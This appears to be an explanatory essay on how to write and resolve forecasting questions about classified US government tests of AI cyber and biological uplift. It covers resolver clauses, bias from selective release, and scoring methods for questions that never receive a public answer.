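In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Outsiders can run the same tasks on a public benchmark, but they can't tell from it what score the government would consider dangerous. No US government threshold for biological or chemical capability appears to be public, and neither does any official finding that a named model gives attackers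 substantial uplift in those fields.

### What outsiders can observe

Classified testing still leaves public traces, though most of them have more than one possible explanation.

| Trace | Example from 2026 | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Designations | The government appears to have announced none, though the October index mentions "a covered model" | Which model it was, and whether it passed the NSA's test |
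| Release delays | The public lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and Commerce lifted its controls on 30 June | Whether a test result, security work or another legal power caused the delay |
| Company statements | OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the company's own highest cybersecurity risk threshold, according to Axios | How the company's threshold compares with the NSA's, and what nondisclosure terms stop it from adding |
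| Testimony and answers to Congress | Khanna asked Commerce to explain by 1 September why CAISI could not publish assessments | Officials can give the important answers in a closed session |
| Court filings | The Vaughn index lists 30 withheld records with dates and page counts | The contents of every record |
| Published assessments | UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the best US models | Whether classified tests would rank the models in the same way |

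## Writing an AI uplift question that a classified result can settle

An obvious forecasting question about the NSA's classified tests is "Will the US government designate an open-weight model a covered frontier model by 31 December 2027?" This matters because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, even if it turns out to be dangerous. The question has a deadline and a yes or no answer, but the answer may be classified, and the documents that define a covered frontier model seem to disagree about whether an open-weight model can be one.

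### What would count as a yes

The White House order sets a threshold for AI models in general and does not exclude open-weight ones. The unpublished framework reportedly excludes them, since Axios' sources said it defines a covered frontier model as closed-source. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers among the unknowns.

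If Axios' sources are right, people forecasting this question are mostly predicting whether officials will change a definition. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a change and a 50% chance that a designation would then follow in time should answer 5%. Readers could not infer from that number how well open-weight models can hack.

The wording has other gaps. A developer could submit a model while it is still closed, receive a designation in May and release the weights in July. By December the model would be both open-weight and designated, although the government designated it when it was closed. "Designate" could mean only a formal decision by the NSA director, or it could also include an email that refers to "a covered model", like those in the October index of withheld records.

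With most forecasting questions, the writer can check that the event has not already happened. Here the government may have made a secret designation before the question opens. A cleared resolver could check, but refusing to open the question would reveal the answer. The simplest solution is to count only designations made after the opening date:

"Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will the NSA director sign a determination that an AI model is a covered frontier model, if the public can already download that model's weights on the day of signature?"

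A statement from the developer could not settle this version of the question. Developers may never learn how the NSA assessed their models, as Breaking Defense points out, so an honest company could deny a designation that exists. A report that the NSA had tested an open-weight model would not settle it either. The agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*) and will presumably test many that it never designates.

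### What a biological uplift question would need

Even a yes resolution would not show how much the model helps attackers, because the NSA's benchmark does not measure uplift. If ten similar models are already free to download, an eleventh could pass the threshold and give attackers almost no additional help.

The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a question about biological uplift would need a different kind of test. The best public example is a trial by the non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models. Assessors judged the results without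 knowing each participant's group.

Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four in the AI group (5.2%). The AI group did better on some individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI slightly hindering novices or doubling their success.

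A forecasting question has to specify which of these results would count as uplift and who counts as a novice. For the biological scenarios in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Experts then graded the attack plans that these people wrote with and without a model. By one measure the model gave expert-level instructions in all four fields tested (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. A question about expert-level help can therefore resolve differently from a question about uplift.

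A result for one type of attacker may not apply to others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mostly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while a state programme may gain relatively less because it starts from a higher level. The review also warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. If a question specifies only "biological uplift", the resolver can choose which type of attacker and which kind of test to use.

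A usable question might be "Will a randomised trial find that novices with model X complete the core laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices with internet access alone, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes equal completion rates?" The question would also need to specify the tasks, the time allowed and whether the model's safeguards are on.

If 6.6% of the internet group succeed, such a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. That is more than four times as many people in total as Active Site recruited. Detecting a fivefold increase, from 5% to 25%, would take fewer than 50 people per group. A government could run a cyber benchmark on its own computers without anyone noticing. It would struggle to hide a trial in which 640 novices spend two months in a laboratory, though it could still classify the results.

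### Three ways to settle the question

An organiser who cannot see the NSA's files could ask about a visible event instead, arrange for a cleared person to announce the answer, or move the whole exercise onto a classified network.

| | Public proxy question | Cleared resolver | Closed platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can forecast | Anyone | Anyone | Cleared staff with access to the network |
| What the public learns | A published result, but not the secret one | Yes, no or cannot say | Nothing, or an average score over many questions |
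| How it is most likely to fail | The visible event and the secret one have different answers | Officials block some answers, or the resolver makes a mistake | The crowd is small, and some members already know the answer |

A proxy question could build on the published assessment of Kimi K3. The best models in it built working attacks for an average of 20 out of 41 software flaws, and Kimi K3 built none. The question might be "By 31 December 2027, will either of the government institutes that assessed Kimi K3 publish a result in which an open-weight model averages at least 20 on the same test?" A count of flaws is a better basis than the assessment's overall capability score. NIST gave Kimi K3's overall score a wider margin of error than other models' scores because Kimi K3's came from this one test.

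A forecaster might reasonably give the proxy a 70% chance and the designation a 5% chance, since open-weight models are improving quickly but the reported definition excludes them. A reader could then mistake the 70% for the chance of a designation.

The proxy also depends on an agency continuing to publish. If there is an 85% chance that an open-weight model reaches the score and a 50% chance that either institute would publish the result, the right forecast is about 43%. Accepting results from other named laboratories that can run the same test would reduce this problem.

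With a cleared resolver, the public can forecast the real question, but announcing the answer can also help attackers. If the answer is yes, they learn that at least one model they can download has passed the NSA's threshold, and if only three are close to the leading closed models, they will not have to search for long. A separate question for each model would show them which ones had passed, so the worked question limits the damage by covering all open-weight models together and resolving once, after the end of the year.

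A closed platform could settle the question on classified evidence, as the ICPM's resolution language allowed, without telling anyone outside the answer. But a closed platform has its own problem, because some cleared people will have seen the determination. If they trade, the price will quickly approach 0% or 100% and reveal the result to everyone else on the network, who may have no need to know it. The organisers would have to exclude testers and anyone else with access to the results, or hide the crowd's forecast until the question closes.

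They would also have to be careful about publishing scores. If people know that the crowd's forecast was 20% and the platform announces a Brier score of 0.64 for the question, they can work out that the answer was yes. Publishing an average over hundreds of questions, as Canada's data allow, avoids the problem.

The cleared resolver is the best of these options for the public, but only if officials agree, before they know the answer, to release it. Without that agreement, a proxy with a clear warning about what it leaves out is safer. A closed platform might help officials plan, but it does little for anyone else.

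### A draft resolver clause

The clause below could accompany the reworded question. No government is known to have accepted anything like it.

1. The question resolves yes if the NSA director signs a determination that meets its terms between 1 January and 31 December 2027, US Eastern Time. Otherwise it resolves no.
2. Before the question opens, the resolver files a copy of the threshold and definition then in force. If the NSA changes either of them in a way that alters the answer, the resolver publishes "cannot say".
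3. The resolver and a second reviewer have permission to read every determination. Neither has worked on the tests, reports to anyone who did, or has forecast or bet on the question.
4. Before the question opens, an official with the power to declassify the answer authorises the resolver in writing to publish "yes", "no" or "cannot say". No official may withdraw this permission because of what the answer turns out to be.
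5. The second reviewer reads the same records separately and writes down an answer before seeing the resolver's. If the two still disagree after comparing their reasons, the resolver publishes "cannot say".
6. The resolver publishes on 31 March 2028, whatever the answer. If nothing appears that day, the question is void.
7. "Cannot say" voids the question. The resolver may use it only for the reasons in points 2 and 5, or if an agency refuses access to the records.

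Point 2 is needed because results can fall very close to a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped experts with a biological protocol. Claude Opus 4.5 improved their scores by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that the company had set in advance. Someone choosing the threshold after seeing the result could have reversed the finding with a small, defensible change.

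The Next Web reported that the NSA's threshold is classified, so the resolver cannot publish it. The resolver could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the threshold's text and a long random number. The code would not reveal the threshold, but a cleared auditor could later use it to confirm that nobody had altered the text.

Independence is harder to arrange. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models as third parties while government agencies keep the final decision. Those centres have secure buildings and expert staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. They could also supply resolvers, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they are more clearly independent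 of the companies than of the agency whose decisions they would check.

One signed determination proves a yes, but to establish a no, the resolver has to know that no such determination exists anywhere, including in compartments they may not have heard of. The resolver therefore needs complete access.

The second reviewer guards against disagreements like those among cleared readers who interpreted the same intelligence reports. The worked question should require little interpretation, since a signature is either there or not. A biological uplift question would need at least three reviewers.

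Point 4 is the most important and the least certain to work. An official who signs the permission in December 2026 may have left by March 2028, and a successor could decide that a yes is too dangerous to release. The clause cannot prevent this, but it would make the refusal visible, because forecasters would know the date an answer was due. It also restricts "cannot say" to reasons that do not depend on how alarming the answer is. If officials said "cannot say" only when the answer was alarming, they would reveal the answer, as they would by using a Glomar response selectively.

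### When officials release only some answers

Without advance permission, officials would probably release reassuring answers more readily than alarming ones. They cannot recall an open-weight model, and announcing that it had passed the threshold would advertise the model.

Suppose organisers ask 1,000 questions like this one, each with a true probability of 30%, and officials release 20% of the positive findings and 80% of the negative ones.

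| | True answer is yes | True answer is no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Withheld | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Sixty of the 620 published answers (9.7%) are yes. If the organisers count unpublished answers as no, the share falls to 60 of all 1,000, or 6%. Either way, a forecaster who correctly answered 30% every time will seem to have greatly overestimated the chance of a yes.

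| Rule for silence | Questions resolved yes | Brier score for answering 30% | Brier score for answering the resolved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No silence, because officials publish everything | 30% | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Silence voids the question | 9.7% | 0.129 | 0.087 |
| Silence counts as no | 6% | 0.114 | 0.056 |

The honest forecaster's own score improves when officials hide most of the positive findings, because there are fewer surprises. But a rival who answers 9.7% beats them by 0.041, the same margin by which the honest forecaster would win if officials published everything. When findings are hidden, the organisers would identify the wrong person as the better forecaster over a few dozen questions, and a formula that gives more weight to people with good records would make the crowd's forecasts worse.

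Voiding unanswered questions therefore works well when they went unanswered for a reason unrelated to the answer, such as a lost file, but fails when officials choose what to withhold.

Someone who knows the release rates can learn from a withheld answer. Of the 380 withheld answers, 240 are yes, so they should raise their estimated probability of yes from 30% to 63%.

If an auditor published the two release rates, the organisers could correct the scores by counting each published yes five times (1/0.2) and each published no 1.25 times (1/0.8), which restores the original 300 and 700. The corrected scores would be noisy because each published yes would carry a lot of weight. Without the rates, outsiders know only that the true number of positive findings is between 60, the number published, and 440, the total if every withheld answer was a yes.

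The bias could also go the other way. A government that wanted to warn people off Chinese models might announce every positive finding about them and withhold the rest. Even if it released only 80% of positive findings and as many as 20% of negative ones, 63% of the published answers would be yes.

### When the resolver is wrong

Publishing every answer does not help if too many are wrong. A resolver might count a model that was still closed when the director signed, or miss a determination in a compartment they could not access.

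Out of 10,000 questions with a true probability of 5%, like the forecast for the worked question, 500 should resolve yes. If the resolver wrongly records a no for 20% of those 500 and a yes for 5% of the other 9,500, the results will include 400 correct yeses and 475 false ones. Of the 875 questions that resolve yes, 54% will be wrong.

The same resolver would do much better on more common events. If 30% of the questions should resolve yes, only about 13% of its yes resolutions would be wrong. When events are rare, even a small error rate on thousands of true negatives produces more false positives than there are real positives.

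The resolver's errors would hardly show in Brier scores. They raise the share of questions that resolve yes from 5% to 8.75%, but a forecaster who always answers 5% scores only 0.001 worse than one who anticipates the errors and always answers 8.75%. The errors would, however, make knowledge much less of an advantage. Someone who knew every true answer and forecast only 0% or 100% would score 0.058, while someone who knew nothing and always answered 8.75% would score 0.080. That lead of 0.022 is less than half the lead of 0.048 with a perfect resolver.

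Requiring a second reviewer to agree would cut the share of recorded yes answers that are wrong to only 7%, if both reviewers have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently. They would disagree on about 11% of questions, which would become void. Real reviewers' mistakes would overlap, so the improvement would be smaller.

These error rates are invented, and nobody has published any for a classified resolver. They are probably too high for a signed determination and may be too low for a finding such as "could meaningfully assist some low-skilled actors".

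### Scoring forecasts without an answer

If officials never release an answer, organisers can still reward forecasters for agreeing with other good forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a study partly funded by IARPA, proposed dividing people with strong records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns a larger bonus the closer they get. Since they expect the other team to be capable and trying hard, their best guess at its forecast should be their best guess at the truth.

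Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did have answers, such as the price of oil about four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for the best accuracy scores, the second competed to come closest to the estimates of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third knew they would not be scored. The median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. On a measure that used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring but still better than no scoring.

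They then asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters how many Americans would die of covid-19 under various policies. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Teams that rely on the same public evidence can agree this closely and still be wrong, and the overall forecasts here were much too low. The combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, while the US reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

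Karger and colleagues list four ways the method can fail. Forecasters may put in too little effort, collude with a friend on the other team, or expect the other team to be biased. They may also have private information, which is the most serious problem for classified questions. Suppose a tester knows that the NSA director has signed a determination, but expects the other team's median forecast to be 20%. The tester will score best by answering 20%, so the method rewards them for ignoring the most valuable evidence anyone has.

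The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it. That works for an obscure newspaper article, but not for evidence in a classified compartment, because the team members' chances of access are not independent. If the rules exclude the whole team, all 50 will miss the evidence.

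Reciprocal scoring is better suited to choosing a proxy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using it to judge how informative questions are. Two teams could estimate how much each of ten visible events would change their view of the secret one. The organisers could then post the most informative.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, takes a different approach. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

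log(x / y)

where x is the share of people who gave it and y is the share that people typically predicted (a geometric mean). Suppose that 100 cleared readers judge whether a written finding amounts to "substantial uplift". Forty answer yes, but the typical prediction was 25%. A yes earns log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. A no, which 60% gave and people expected from 75%, earns −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions about the others.

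The scheme rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A reader who sees substantial uplift will expect "yes" to be more common than the other readers predict, and so will expect an honest "yes" to score well. The scheme suits disputes about what a vague finding means, where the organiser wants to know how readers sincerely interpret it.

It is less suitable for establishing facts. If all 100 readers trust the same faulty test, they can be honest and still wrong. Prelec's proof also assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs, while classified panels are small and their members have read different files. A later version works for yes/no questions with as few as three people, but still assumes the shared beliefs. Honesty also isn't the only stable strategy, because a group that agreed to swap yes and no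 would earn the same scores.

### A private test with published scores

A test's results can be published even if its questions are secret. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) used a biology test whose questions stayed private, although researchers published how well people and AI models did on it.

In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%. Participants then considered 13 hypothetical advances in AI. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems.

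Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the test only after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to give the test to five teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best team in April 2025. They could settle the question by comparing the model's score with the human benchmark. Outsiders didn't need to see the test items, but they still had to trust SecureBio to grade the answers fairly.

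A forecasting question needs careful wording even when the score is public. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only the text questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, leaving out 172 of the 279 questions because they require images. A question about "the score on the Virology Capabilities Test" would have to specify which version counts.

The risk forecasts are much harder to check than the test score. If no such epidemic occurs in 2028, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will both receive almost perfect Brier scores. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is also not necessarily an effect of the virology skills themselves. The scenario had AI reaching that level by early 2026, and participants may have assumed that such rapid progress would also bring other dangerous capabilities.

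The experts thought that precautions could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the model protections included keeping the weights of leading models closed. An open-weight model with the same abilities would defeat those protections.

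In a follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site trial before its results were known. This time the forecasters expected too much of AI. Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Superforecasters came closest with 16%, and virologists did worst with 40%.

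Forecasters therefore underestimated how soon AI would match experts on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. A designation based on test scores could mislead people about uplift in the same way. Sixty-five people answered again after seeing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk and nine raised it.

They also made forecasts that remain open. The median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. To score these forecasts, someone will have to run the trial again and publish two percentages, which would reveal nothing about how to make a virus.
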